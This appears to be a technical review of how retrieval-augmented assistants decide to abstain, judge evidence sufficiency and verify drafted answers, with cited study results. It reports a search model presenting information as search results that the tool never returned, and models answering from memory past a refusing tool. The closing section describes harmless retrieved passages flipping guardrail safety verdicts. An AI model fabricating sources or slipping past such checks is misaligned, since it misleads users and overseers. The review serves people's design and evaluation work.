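When Carolina Guide refuses a question as out of scope, it offers clickable rewordings that rely on a keyword match. The match shows that a permitted document contains the student's words, but the document may not answer the suggested question. Torkian and Zhou have not yet run user tests to measure how often students click the suggestions, how satisfied they are and how often a suggestion is wrong.

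Spaeh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning*, developed a method that learns from earlier questions which ones the system can answer. They built it for agents that answer questions about company invoices and orders. When a question fails, the method works as follows:

1. A model replaces the specific values with labels, so that "How many invoices were processed in September 2021?" becomes "How many invoices were processed in [timespan]?"
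2. The system finds up to five similar past questions that it could answer and five that it could not, each with an explanation.
3. The model uses these examples to write a similar question that the system should be able to answer.
4. The model fills in the user's original values, and replaces any that caused the failure.

The method needs no hand-labelled examples, because a model labels each past question after the system has tried to answer it. In tests with GPT-4o, the suggestions were more often answerable than those written from a fixed set of examples, and about 500 past questions were enough to learn from. Some suggestions still failed, and the system could not always answer even the questions it had answered before.

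Spaeh and colleagues judged the suggested questions with GPT-4o and by their similarity to the original question, without asking users. A suggestion can be similar to the original question but have a different meaning. In one of their examples, a question about the average number of days payments were late led to a suggestion about the total number of invoices paid late. The system can answer that, but it isn't what the user wanted to know.

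A university assistant could reply to the electives question by suggesting "Which electives count towards my degree?" It should run the search for each suggestion before showing it, so that the student doesn't click on one and get a second refusal. These searches would take longer than a keyword match, but the system would run them only after declining a question.

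## Deciding whether the retrieved evidence is sufficient

A passage can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. For the internship question, an embedding search would rank "Students may earn up to 12 credits for a summer internship abroad" highly, although the passage doesn't mention the language requirement.

Insufficient passages can do more harm than no passages. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Google's open model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context.

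### A definition that needs no answer key

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, give a precise definition. A question Q with retrieved context C has sufficient context if and only if there is some answer A′ that is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace. The definition has several consequences:

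- A system can apply it to live questions, because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.
- The context has to supply the links between facts. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born.
- The context has to settle ambiguities. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish the country, because there is a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille would settle it.
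- False context can be sufficient. Last year's calendar is sufficient for the drop-deadline question, although it gives the wrong date.

The label is a plain yes or no for the whole question, so a system that gives partial answers has to apply it to each part separately.

Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro this definition and one worked example, then compared its labels with human ones on 115 difficult cases. It got 107 right (93%), labelling four insufficient contexts as sufficient and four sufficient ones as insufficient. A cheaper model, FLAMe, labelled 10 of the 53 insufficient contexts as sufficient. FLAMe reads long contexts in pieces and accepts the context if any single piece is sufficient, so it can also reject a sufficient context when the answer depends on two pieces.

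### Adding the model's confidence

A system that abstains whenever the context is insufficient will lose some correct answers. The strongest models Joren and colleagues tested, all from 2024, correctly answered 35 to 62% of questions when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, some came from the model's training, and in others the passage supplied one fact the model lacked.

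Joren and colleagues therefore combine two signals. The answering model gives its answer along with a probability c that the answer is correct, and FLAMe supplies a label s, which is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression, fitted to questions with known answers, turns these into one score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁s + b₂c))

The system abstains if the score is below a threshold chosen by the operator. Suppose the fitted weights are b₀ = −3, b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 4, and the threshold is 0.7. The system then answers if the model's confidence is at least 0.46 when the context is sufficient, or at least 0.96 when it is insufficient.

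This method was usually more accurate than using confidence alone when both answered the same share of questions. When the system answered only the questions it rated safest, the gain was over 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, whose questions often link two articles. On a harder set, the regression gave Gemma's sufficiency label a weight of zero, so there was no gain.

The university's assistant has less reason to use confidence this way, because the test questions were about public facts, which a model is far more likely to know than one university's rules. A confidence score also requires a draft answer, so only the sufficiency label lets the assistant refuse before drafting one.

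### Cut-offs and classifiers

There are several other ways to make the decision:

| Mechanism | How it decides | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity cut-off | Compares search scores with a threshold | Sample questions for setting the threshold |
| Sufficiency classifier | A separate model judges the question and passages | An extra model call |
| Instruction | The answering model judges for itself | A sentence in the prompt |
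| Quotation rule | The answering model must first find a supporting sentence | A prompt, and software to check the quotation |
| Training | The model learns from rewards for correct judgements | Access to the model's weights, and labelled passages |

A similarity cut-off, such as Carolina Guide's limit of 0.15, tests only relevance, so the internship passage would pass easily. The right threshold also depends on the embedding model, as it does for a similarity router. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) describe a research assistant that requires a similarity of 0.62 for material from outside its own collection. They set this value using 30 search results, whose scores ranged from about 0.57 to 0.77, so a limit of 0.15 would have excluded none of them.

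In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) measured how well several detectors recognise a failed search. They ran 557 questions twice, once against 21 million Wikipedia passages and once after removing the articles that held the answer. A perfect detector would flag every question in the second run and none in the first. The table gives results for searches by Qwen3 8B on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search-engine queries, and on HotpotQA.

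| Detector | Unanswerable questions flagged (NQ / HotpotQA) | Answerable questions flagged (NQ / HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the keyword scores | 16% / 37% | 5% / 7% |
| Cross-encoder, strict threshold | 26% / 39% | 4% / 6% |
| Cross-encoder, looser threshold | 46% / 61% | 8% / 11% |
| Language-model judge | 61% / 71% | 28% / 34% |

The score-based detector used 14 statistics, including the gaps between the top results, but missed most of the unanswerable questions. The language-model judge caught the most of them but also wrongly flagged about three in ten answerable questions.

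In some of those false alarms, the judge may have been right that the passages were insufficient. "Answerable" here means that the answer is somewhere in the collection, but a particular search can fail to find it. The user would still get a false refusal, so the system should often search again before refusing.

### Instructions to abstain

The simplest mechanism is an instruction. In Mohammadi's small study, a single sentence almost eliminated invented answers to parts of a question that the documents didn't cover. Instructions achieved less in tests by Xie and colleagues at Apple and Duke University, who gave six models a search tool and a mixture of sound and defective questions. Telling the models that abstaining was a valid response raised the share of defective questions they declined from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on the sound questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. When the researchers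 added examples of good abstentions, the models declined 63.4% of the defective questions, with accuracy on the sound ones at 69.6%.

Instructions to abstain work much less well when a passage is misleading. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters). Each question came with five passages. In the "missing" condition, none contained the answer. In the "misleading" condition, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a false one, for example changing the singer Tami Lynn to "Anne Archer", and the other four passages did not contain the answer.

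When told to abstain if the context lacked enough information, the models answered at most 1% of questions in the missing condition. In the misleading condition they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% across models and question sets. In 63% of these answers, the model repeated the planted name. Asking the models to reason step by step about sufficiency lowered the average only to 37.8%.

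However, the altered passage is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. A model that answers from it has followed the instruction, which was to check whether the information is there, not whether it is true. The models were also unlikely to spot the error from memory, since they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without any passages.

Setiawan also tried having the system compare each answer with one the model gave from memory, and abstain if the two conflicted. This cut answers in the misleading condition to 13.3%, but it also discarded about half of the correct answers that the models gave when the passages were sound. A second version, which used a separate model to look for passages that contradicted the remembered answer, discarded 31% of those correct answers and cut answers in the misleading condition to 14.0%. Neither version would suit a university, because a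 general model has no reliable memory of the university's rules. Removing last year's calendar from the collection is a better defence than relying on the model to reject it.

### A quotation before the answer

MuninAI's reading agent must quote the exact sentence that supports its answer or report that it found none. This rule makes it harder to treat a related passage as an answer. For the internship question, the agent could still quote the sentence about 12 credits, but a person or a later check could detect that it doesn't mention the language requirement. The rule does not prevent such misreadings. Fischer and colleagues found that the agent misinterpreted a genuine quotation in about 9% of its positive answers.

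To test the whole system, they ran 50 questions that each depend on one scientific paper, with web access turned off, then ran them again after deleting those papers from the collection. For each model, the table covers the questions it had answered correctly before the paper was deleted.

| Model | Answered correctly with the paper | Abstained after its removal | Gave a wrong answer after its removal |
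|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 32 | 28 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 20 | 16 | 0 |

These are good results from a small test, but they can't be attributed to the quotation rule alone, because the system also searched repeatedly and read whole papers. The drawback of its caution is that the three models abstained on 30 to 42% of the questions even when the right paper was in the collection.

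### Training that rewards abstention

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, trained small models to judge sufficiency, quote the evidence and then answer. They built the training data by taking questions with known supporting passages and making sure that the passages were present for about half of the examples and absent for the rest. The remaining passages came from several search methods, so the insufficient examples still looked relevant. The model earned a reward in stages:

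| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, wrong judgement of sufficiency | 0.5 |
| Correctly declares the evidence insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correctly declares the evidence sufficient | 1.5 + r |

Here r measures how closely the quoted evidence and the answer match the reference text. Suppose the model believes that the evidence is sufficient with probability p. Declaring it sufficient earns 0.5 + p(1 + r) on average, and declaring it insufficient earns 0.5 + (1 − p). The first is larger when

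p > 1 / (2 + r)

If r is 1, the model does better by answering whenever p exceeds one third, even if it estimates that the evidence is probably insufficient. A designer can make the assistant more cautious by increasing the reward for a correct abstention.

In the results below, a language-model judge decided whether the model answered an answerable question correctly or declined an unanswerable one. QASPER is a set of questions about scientific papers.

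| Model | QASPER, answerable | QASPER, unanswerable | HotpotQA, answerable | HotpotQA, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 70.6% | 30.7% | 27.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 70.1% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 44.6% |

Training greatly improved abstention on QASPER. On HotpotQA, the prompted Llama refused far too often, but after training it answered too readily. Zhao and colleagues say Llama's results follow similar trends to Qwen's, but training moved the two models in opposite directions on unanswerable HotpotQA questions.

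They also count hedges as abstention. After declaring the evidence insufficient, the model may still offer an answer from memory with a warning. Because the declaration has its own marker in the output, an operator's software could delete any answer that follows it. The university should do this for the internship question, where a guess, even with a warning, could lead a student to miss the language requirement.

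### What searching does to abstention

A search tool lets a model look for missing evidence, but it also provides more material from which the model can build a wrong answer. Xie and colleagues at Apple and Duke asked nine models 1,188 questions, half of them defective, with and without search. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but abstention accuracy, the share of defective questions that the models declined to answer directly, fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

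Most of that fall comes from one weak model, Hermes3 3B, whose abstention dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. No other model lost more than six points, and Kimi K2 gained slightly. Without Hermes3, the average fell by about 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%. The published average without search also appears to be about a point too high, since the nine models' individual figures average 53.6%. For most of these models, search greatly improved answers but made abstention slightly worse.

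The larger cost was computation. Xie and colleagues measure it in tokens per correctness (TPC):

TPC = Σ (g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses

For each question, g is the number of tokens the model writes, x the number it reads and s the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices, so one search costs as much as writing 500 tokens. A response is correct if it gives the right answer to an answerable question or abstains on a defective one. Search doubled the average TPC from 382 to 765.

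Suppose an assistant handles ten questions with one search each. It writes 300 tokens and reads 2,000 per question, which TPC counts as 1,300, and gets eight right, so the TPC is 13,000 / 8 = 1,625. With three searches per question, it writes 600 tokens and reads 6,000, which TPC counts as 3,600, and gets nine right. The TPC rises to 4,000, but the one additional correct response added 23,000 to the total. An operator deciding whether to allow more searches should consider that increase as well as the average. TPC also treats an invented answer and a false refusal as equally bad, so the two still need to be counted separately.

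Extra searches eventually stop helping. As o4-mini's search limit rose from 0 to 19, its answers stopped improving at around seven, but its abstention kept getting worse and its TPC kept rising.

The content of the retrieved documents also affects whether models abstain. Six models abstained only 16 to 20% of the time when every document seemed to support an answer to a defective question, but 89 to 99% of the time when every document suggested that there was no answer. Documents suggesting that there was no answer made up only 13 to 22% of the search results, because people seldom write down what is unknown. Similarly, a university's documents list what counts towards the language requirement but rarely mention what nobody has decided.

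### Why a search loop has no fixed stopping point

In a basic pipeline, a sufficiency check fits between retrieval and the answer. Fischer and colleagues argue that an agentic loop has no boundary between these steps, because it mixes searching with answering. Another search may supply the evidence that was missing.

Running the check after every search gives it more chances to make a mistake. In Joren and colleagues' test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly passed four of the 53 insufficient cases, or 7.5%. If these errors were independent, eight checks on the internship question would have about a 46% chance (1 − 0.925⁸) of passing insufficient evidence at least once. Errors on similar passages are probably correlated, so the real figure should be lower.

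A designer can still create a boundary. For example, the software could require the model to declare that it has finished searching, then check all the collected passages together before allowing an answer. The check would then run once per declaration instead of once per search. The model would still have to decide when to stop searching, though, and models are poor at this.

*HopRefusalBench* shows how the position of an unanswerable step affects that decision. Xie and colleagues (not the team at Apple and Duke) placed the step at the start, in the middle or at the end of a chain of linked facts. The table gives invented examples of each position and shows how often three of the ten models declined for the right reason.

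| Position | Example | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "What is the capital of the country that won the 2030 World Cup?" | 16.7% | 22.2% | 29.6% |
| Middle | "What is the capital of the country that won the World Cup held 100 years after the first?" | 7.8% | 11.7% | 31.2% |
| End | "Which country won the World Cup held 100 years after the first?" | 38.5% | 36.9% | 55.4% |

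All ten models did best when the defect came last. When it comes earlier, there is still a plausible next step, such as finding a capital, and the model may go on to it without noticing that the earlier step failed. This is another reason to check each finding before the next search depends on it, as *PANINI-DR* does.

Qwen3.5 397B had the best overall result, 42.9%, and was the only model that declined correctly more often with search than without. GPT-5.4 correctly declined about 253 of the 889 questions without search. With search, it got about 92 of these wrong but correctly declined about 63 others.

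Models that stopped too late failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 answered 73% of the questions as if they were sound and almost never ran out of searches. Qwen3.6 27B answered only 26% this way, but on 55% it used all eight permitted searches without giving a final response. A system with a low rate of invented answers can therefore still be one that often fails to reach a decision. The models had no instruction to abstain and ran with their reasoning modes turned off.

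### A search tool that refuses

An ordinary search tool returns its top results even when none of them helps. Chandradevan and colleagues tested what agents do when the tool instead returns a message that it found nothing reliable. They used a perfect detector, which refused every search when the answer was missing from the collection, so that detection errors would not affect the results. The table shows how often the agents abstained, averaged over the two question sets.

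| Agent | Ordinary tool | Ordinary tool, instruction in the prompt | Tool refuses and explains | Tool also suggests answering "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | Not tested | 1% | 5% |

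The two Qwen models and Haiku usually accepted the refusal, but the tool had to withhold the passages to have an effect. A weaker message, which warned of low confidence but still showed the passages, raised Qwen3 8B's abstention rate only from 14% to 18%.

Search-R1, a small search model trained with rewards for exact answers, often presented information as search results when the tool had never returned it. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory and were right on 39% of the unanswerable questions. Answering from memory would be a serious fault in an assistant limited to one university's documents.

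The prompt worked better than the tool's message on the two newer Claude models, but neither made them abstain on more than about a fifth of the questions. Chandradevan and colleagues combined the two only on the Qwen models. An operator who needs reliable refusals should therefore have software end the process when the search fails, rather than leave the decision to the answering model.

A real detector also makes mistakes. With the language-model judge, Qwen3 8B abstained on 54% and 57% of the unanswerable questions in the two sets, far below its 94% average with the perfect detector. Better detection would help the agents that accept a refusal more than better wording would.

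### When another search is worthwhile

A system that stops early can miss answers it could have found, and Fischer and colleagues have evidence of this. When restricted to its own collection, MuninAI abstained on 49 of 199 questions with Qwen3.6 and on 55 with Qwen3.8. With access to scholarly databases and the web, it correctly answered 34 of the 49 and 41 of the 55. The total number of wrong answers barely changed, from 10 to 13 with Qwen3.6 and from 12 to 10 with Qwen3.8.

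All of those questions had answers, whereas every question in *HopRefusalBench* was defective. The results are compatible, because more searching helps when there is something to find. A system has to estimate how likely it is that the documents contain an answer, and each failed search is evidence that they don't. Suppose the documents cover 70% of students' questions, and a search finds the right passage 80% of the time when one exists.

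| Failed searches so far | Chance that the documents cover the question | Chance that the next search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 56% |
| 1 | 32% | 25% |
| 2 | 9% | 7% |
| 3 | 2% | 1% |

These figures apply only if the searches are independent. If the model repeats its first query, the second search will add almost nothing, so a new search should use different words or a different search method.

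The system should search again when

pV > qL + c

Here p is the chance that the search leads to a correct answer, and V is the value of that answer compared with abstaining. Similarly, q is the chance that the search leads to a wrong answer, and L is the harm that answer does. The cost of the search is c. If L is twice V, q is 5% and c is negligible, p has to exceed 10%. In the table, a second search is worthwhile but a third is not.

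The rule also depends on where the system searches next. Searching the web helped MuninAI because a scientific fact is the same wherever it appears. For the internship question, the web mostly has other universities' rules, so a wider search would raise q much more than p. The university's assistant should try new queries within its own collection and then stop.

The assistant should also record why each attempt failed. MuninAI distinguishes four cases: the agent read the document but didn't find the answer, the agent couldn't open the document, the document was outside the permitted part of the collection, or the reference matched several documents. Only the first case is evidence that the answer is missing. If the software can't read a scanned copy of the calendar, the assistant should report the fault to staff instead of telling the student that no deadline exists.

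## Checking the drafted answer

Even when the retrieved passages are sufficient, a model can misread them or add something they do not contain. Suppose the university's assistant drafts this reply to the graduation question: "To graduate in May, apply by 1 March. Apply through the student portal. The registrar confirms by email. A late application costs $50." The academic calendar contains everything except the fee. The model invented the fee, and a check of the draft should catch it.

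### From a draft to a score

The check first splits the draft into claims that make sense on their own, so "a late application" becomes "a late application to graduate". The claims must also keep words such as "not" and "most", because dropping them changes what the passages need to show. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the splitting model only the answer, so the passages can't influence how it words the claims.

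Next, the check matches each claim to passages. The Verifier in MARO, the five-stage system for Korean policy reports, uses the passages the system has already retrieved and ignores the system's intermediate drafts. *RH-RAG* (Singh, 2026) instead runs a new search for each claim and takes the five best passages. A new search can find support the first one missed, but it can also return outdated documents, such as last year's calendar. *SoK* warns that a system may attach irrelevant evidence to a claim only because the format requires a source.

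A model then judges each claim. Yu and colleagues use three labels: the passages support the claim, contradict it, or don't settle it. The invented fee gets the third label, but it would get the second if the calendar said that late applications are free.

The support for one claim may be spread over several passages. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an answer says that verified new users can extend a free trial once, by seven days. One sentence in the source restricts extensions to the free trial, another restricts them to new users who have verified their identity, and a third gives the length. No single chunk contains all three, so a judge that reads chunk by chunk finds no support. Their system therefore judges every claim a second time against the whole retrieved text. With this second check, the system caught 71.8% of faulty answers on one test set, up from 65.5%, but results on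 a larger test set did not improve overall.

Finally, the check computes the score:

groundedness = supported claims / all claims

The graduation draft has four claims, three of them supported, so its groundedness is 0.75. What happens next depends on the system's rule.

| System | Rule | Result for the graduation draft |
|---|---|---|
| MARO with its refusal guard | Refuse below 0.5, label "partial" from 0.5 to 0.8, pass from 0.8 | The student receives the draft, invented fee included |
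| RH-RAG | Rewrite below 0.8 | The system rewrites the sentence about the fee |
| RT4CHART | Flag the answer if any claim lacks support | The system flags the draft |

### Average or worst claim

An average treats all claims as equally important. The fee is only one claim in four, but it is half of what the student asked. Adding harmless detail also raises the average. With one more supported claim, such as the registrar's opening hours, the draft would score 4/5 = 0.8 and pass RH-RAG's threshold with the invented fee still in it. A draft with two unsupported claims out of four would score 0.5, just enough to avoid MARO's refusal. The score also depends on how the draft is split into claims. Treating the deadline and the portal as one claim would lower the original score from 3/4 to 2/3.

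Khoeurn and colleagues audited 20 MARO answers, all from cases where MARO had been more complete than the basic pipeline. The retrieved passages supported 79% of the 195 claims and contradicted 10%, yet 14 of the answers had at least one bad claim. Most answers can therefore contain a bad claim even when the average support rate is near 80%.

Scoring by the worst claim avoids this problem but makes the system very sensitive to the checker's mistakes. If the checker wrongly rejected 5% of supported claims, and these errors were independent, it would flag 19% of entirely correct answers with four claims and 40% of those with ten. If every flag led to a refusal, the system would refuse the most complete answers most often. A low score on one claim is therefore better used to trigger a second look at the draft than to withhold all of it.

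### How often the check is wrong

Yu and colleagues tested their check on two sets of answers with labelled errors. Precision here is the share of flagged answers that were faulty, and recall is the share of faulty answers that the check flagged.

| Test set | Judge model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ (408 answers) | GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 71.8% |
| RAGTruth++ (408 answers) | GLM-4.7 | 80.8% | 98.3% |
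| RAGTruth-Enhance (2,675 answers) | GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| RAGTruth-Enhance (2,675 answers) | GLM-4.7 | 66.3% | 99.2% |

The paper describes performance as broadly stable across the two models, but an operator would notice a large difference. With GPT-4o mini, the check missed more than a quarter of the faulty answers in the first set. With GLM-4.7, it missed almost none, but a third of its alarms in the second set were false. Precision would probably be even lower in a system that makes fewer errors, because good answers would then account for a larger share of the alarms.

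The labels are uncertain too. When annotators rechecked the 408 answers, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865, so some apparent false alarms may be real but unmarked errors. For the larger set, Yu and colleagues had a language model choose which of the original labels to review, and two of the researchers then decided those cases. That procedure may favour a check that also relies on a language model's judgement.

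Splitting the answer into claims helped more with locating faults than with detecting faulty answers. A single prompt that gave GPT-4o mini the whole answer and all the passages had a recall of 63.0% on RAGTruth++, about nine points below the full method, with slightly better precision. But at marking the faulty words, the full method had an F1 score of 40.4 out of 100, compared with 8.1 for the single prompt. An operator who only wants to flag faulty answers could start with the single prompt, but correcting an answer requires knowing which sentence to change.

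### Repair, shorten, refuse or refer

Singh designed RH-RAG to repair drafts for organisations that write long reports from confidential documents, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on their own computers. It runs a new search for each claim that fails the check, and a separate agent rewrites only the unsupported sentences. The check then runs again, for up to three rounds. For the graduation draft, the system might search for "late graduation application fee" and find the right figure in a fee schedule. But if no document states a fee, the claim may still be unsupported after the third round. The designer has to decide what happens then, because releasing the draft would defeat the purpose of the check. *SoK* estimates that checking and revising a complete draft roughly doubles the time needed to produce an answer.

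Shortening is simpler. The system deletes the doubtful claims and keeps the rest. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives each claim c the score

R(c) = max over d of [sim(x, d) × sim(c, d)]

where x is the question, d is a retrieved passage, sim is cosine similarity, and any negative product counts as zero. The method sets a cut-off using answers with labelled claims, and afterwards needs no judge model to filter new answers. However, the score measures closeness rather than support. Suppose a passage about late applications has a similarity of 0.8 to the graduation question and 0.9 to the invented fee, so the fee scores 0.72. If the best passage for the email confirmation has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, that claim scores 0.48. A cut-off of 0.5 would delete the true claim and keep the false one.

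*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested filters of this kind and found that they can achieve high factuality scores by returning empty or vague answers, even when the passages contain what the user wanted. The filters also worked poorly with distracting passages and with data unlike those used to set the cut-off. An operator who shortens answers should therefore measure how much useful content is left as well as how much of it is true.

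Even if the assistant is right to remove the fee, doing so silently may leave the student unaware that half the question is unanswered. The reply should state what the documents lack, and could name the office to ask. The assistant should refuse outright only if nothing useful in the draft survives the check. Repairs and deletions change the text, so the checks should run again on the final version.

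### Supported answers that break a rule

A groundedness check cannot enforce the operator's rules. A draft that recommends two electives from the department's handbook can have a groundedness of 1, but it still breaks the operator's ban on course recommendations. A policy check compares the draft with the rules instead.

| Draft | Groundedness check | Policy check |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct graduation deadline | Passes | Passes |
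| Adds an invented late fee | Fails | Passes |
| Recommends two electives from the handbook | Passes | Fails |
| Recommends an elective that does not exist | Fails | Fails |

Carolina Guide's Policy Guardrail is a check of this second kind. In Torkian and Zhou's guardrail test, the system refused 12 of the 14 questions it should have refused: all five requests for course recommendations, all three questions involving personal data, and four of the five that invited speculation. Torkian and Zhou counted refusals by the whole system, so their results don't show how many came from the check on the question and how many from the check on the draft. An operator who logs the two separately can tell whether the second check catches enough to justify running it.

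### MARO's refusal guard

Khoeurn and colleagues measured the effect of a guard that replaces any answer scoring below 0.5 on a groundedness check with a fixed refusal. If the software can't read the Verifier's output, the answer goes out unchanged. They also tested expanded retrieval, which uses a knowledge graph to add linked passages to the pool before reranking.

The table gives the counts for three runs with Qwen3 14B. Each run used the same ten unanswerable and 90 answerable questions.

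| System | Unanswerable: cleanly refused | Unanswerable: hedged | Unanswerable: answered | Answerable: falsely refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARO without the guard | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 7 | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| MARO with the guard | 7, 5, 6 | 3, 5, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 11, 9, 7 |
| MARO with expanded retrieval only | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 8, 7 | 3, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| MARO with the guard and expanded retrieval | 8, 8, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 8, 6 |
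| Basic pipeline | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 18, 19, 18 |

With the guard, MARO cleanly refused 5 to 7 of the 10 unanswerable questions and no longer answered any of them without a warning. However, it also refused 7 to 11 of the 90 questions it should have answered. The basic pipeline refused all 10 unanswerable questions but made about twice as many false refusals.

Combining the guard with expanded retrieval gave eight correct refusals and six to eight false ones, which was better than the guard alone. Expanded retrieval on its own produced no refusals, so the refusals came from the guard. The improvement over the guard alone may be chance, because repeating ten questions three times gives less evidence than asking thirty different ones. With so few questions, even the basic pipeline's perfect score has a 95% interval from 72% to 100%.

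The hedged answers that got past the guard probably show a limit of groundedness as a measure. One unanswerable question was about the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for its on-demand bus service. Without the guard, MARO's reply said that the figure was missing and then described general bus subsidies from 2019 and 2020. If passages support those older figures, such a reply can score high on groundedness without answering the question. To catch it, the check would also have to test whether the supported claims address what the user wanted.

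The Verifier may have caused the false refusals by rejecting good claims, or the draft may have been poor even though the documents could answer the question. In the second case, a refusal spares the user a wrong answer. But the guard did not improve correctness on the answerable questions, where the average score was 1.37 out of 2 with it and 1.46 without it. Over all 100 questions the difference was −0.027, with an interval from −0.107 to 0.060, because better refusals on the unanswerable questions offset some of the loss. Deleting or repairing the unsupported claims might have kept more useful content, but Khoeurn and colleagues did not test this.

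### Requiring a citation

Counting citations takes much less work than judging claims. Torkian and Zhou ran 60 questions through Carolina Guide with three different minimums, and two annotators reviewed 20 answers from each setting.

| Minimum number of citations | Questions refused | Reviewed answers with unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% (3 of 60) | 2 of 20 |
| One | 6.7% (4 of 60) | 0 of 20 |
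| Three | 10.0% (6 of 60) | 0 of 20 |

Torkian and Zhou's sample is too small to support their conclusion that requiring one citation eliminates unsupported claims. The difference between two and zero faulty answers is well within chance (p = 0.49), and zero faulty answers in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

The downside is just as uncertain, because requiring one citation added a single refusal and the results do not separate correct refusals from false ones. Requiring one still seems a reasonable default, because an answer with no source gives the student nothing to verify. There is less reason to require three, since a drop deadline may appear in only one document and the stricter rule added two refusals without any measured benefit.

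### Verifying the evidence before writing

A system can also check its evidence before it drafts anything. Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenT*, describe an assistant for staff at Bloomberg that works in four steps:

1. A model copies relevant passages word for word from the retrieved documents and records the address of each source.
2. Software measures how much of each copied passage really occurs in that source.
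3. The software keeps passages that match well, trims those that match partly, and searches the other retrieved documents for those that don't match at all. If it finds a good match there, it corrects the address. Otherwise it drops the passage.
4. A second model call writes the answer using only the passages that remain.

For a passage p and a document d, the measure is

overlap(p, d) = five-word sequences in p that also occur in d / all five-word sequences in p

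and a passage matches well if its overlap exceeds 0.7.

Kabra and colleagues tested EvidenT on about 500 questions from a month-long pilot with Bloomberg staff. With direct prompting, 31% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 18% from Llama 3.3 70B cited an address that the search had not returned. With EvidenT, none did. Groundedness rose from 52% to 77% for the smaller model and from 73% to 93% for the larger. However, the paper uses the term differently, counting an answer as grounded if it cites at least one document that experts had marked as sufficient, whatever share of the answer's claims that document supports.

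The average response time rose from about 10 seconds to about 12, with a spread of three seconds either way. The increase is small because the software comparison takes almost no time and the second model call processes only the selected passages. This makes the method attractive for an assistant whose answers stay close to the source text, which is the use Kabra and colleagues intend.

The overlap threshold allows serious errors. A 40-word passage contains 36 five-word sequences, and changing one word breaks at most five of them, so the overlap is still at least 31/36 = 0.86. If the model copied "12 October" as "21 October", the software would keep the passage with the wrong date. It would likewise keep any passage of 21 words or more with one wrong word. Replacing the model's copy with the matching text from the document would remove this risk.

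As with MuninAI's quotation rule, a perfect copy can fail to answer the question, and EvidenT's instructions make this problem worse. When a simple factual question has no explicit answer in the documents, the instruction is to summarize related information, and the sample reply doesn't mention that the answer is missing. For how-to questions, the instruction is to hedge. A university could keep the copying step but would need to change these instructions so that the assistant abstains. It would still need a policy check on the final answer.

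### How retrieved text disturbs safety verdicts

A groundedness check needs the retrieved passages, but a check for harmful content may do worse with them. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models as guardrails. Each model classified the same material as "safe" or "unsafe" twice, once without retrieved text and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached to the question. A verdict "flips" if it differs between the two runs.

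| Check | Material | Verdicts that flipped | Flips that reversed a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the question | 6,795 harmful questions | 10.9% | 72% |
| On the answer | 54,179 answers to those questions | 8.4% | 64% (of 150 labelled by hand) |

The flip rate varied widely between models, from 3% to 24% on questions, which the averages don't show. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable guardrail for questions but the least stable for answers, so an operator should test a guardrail in the position where it will run.

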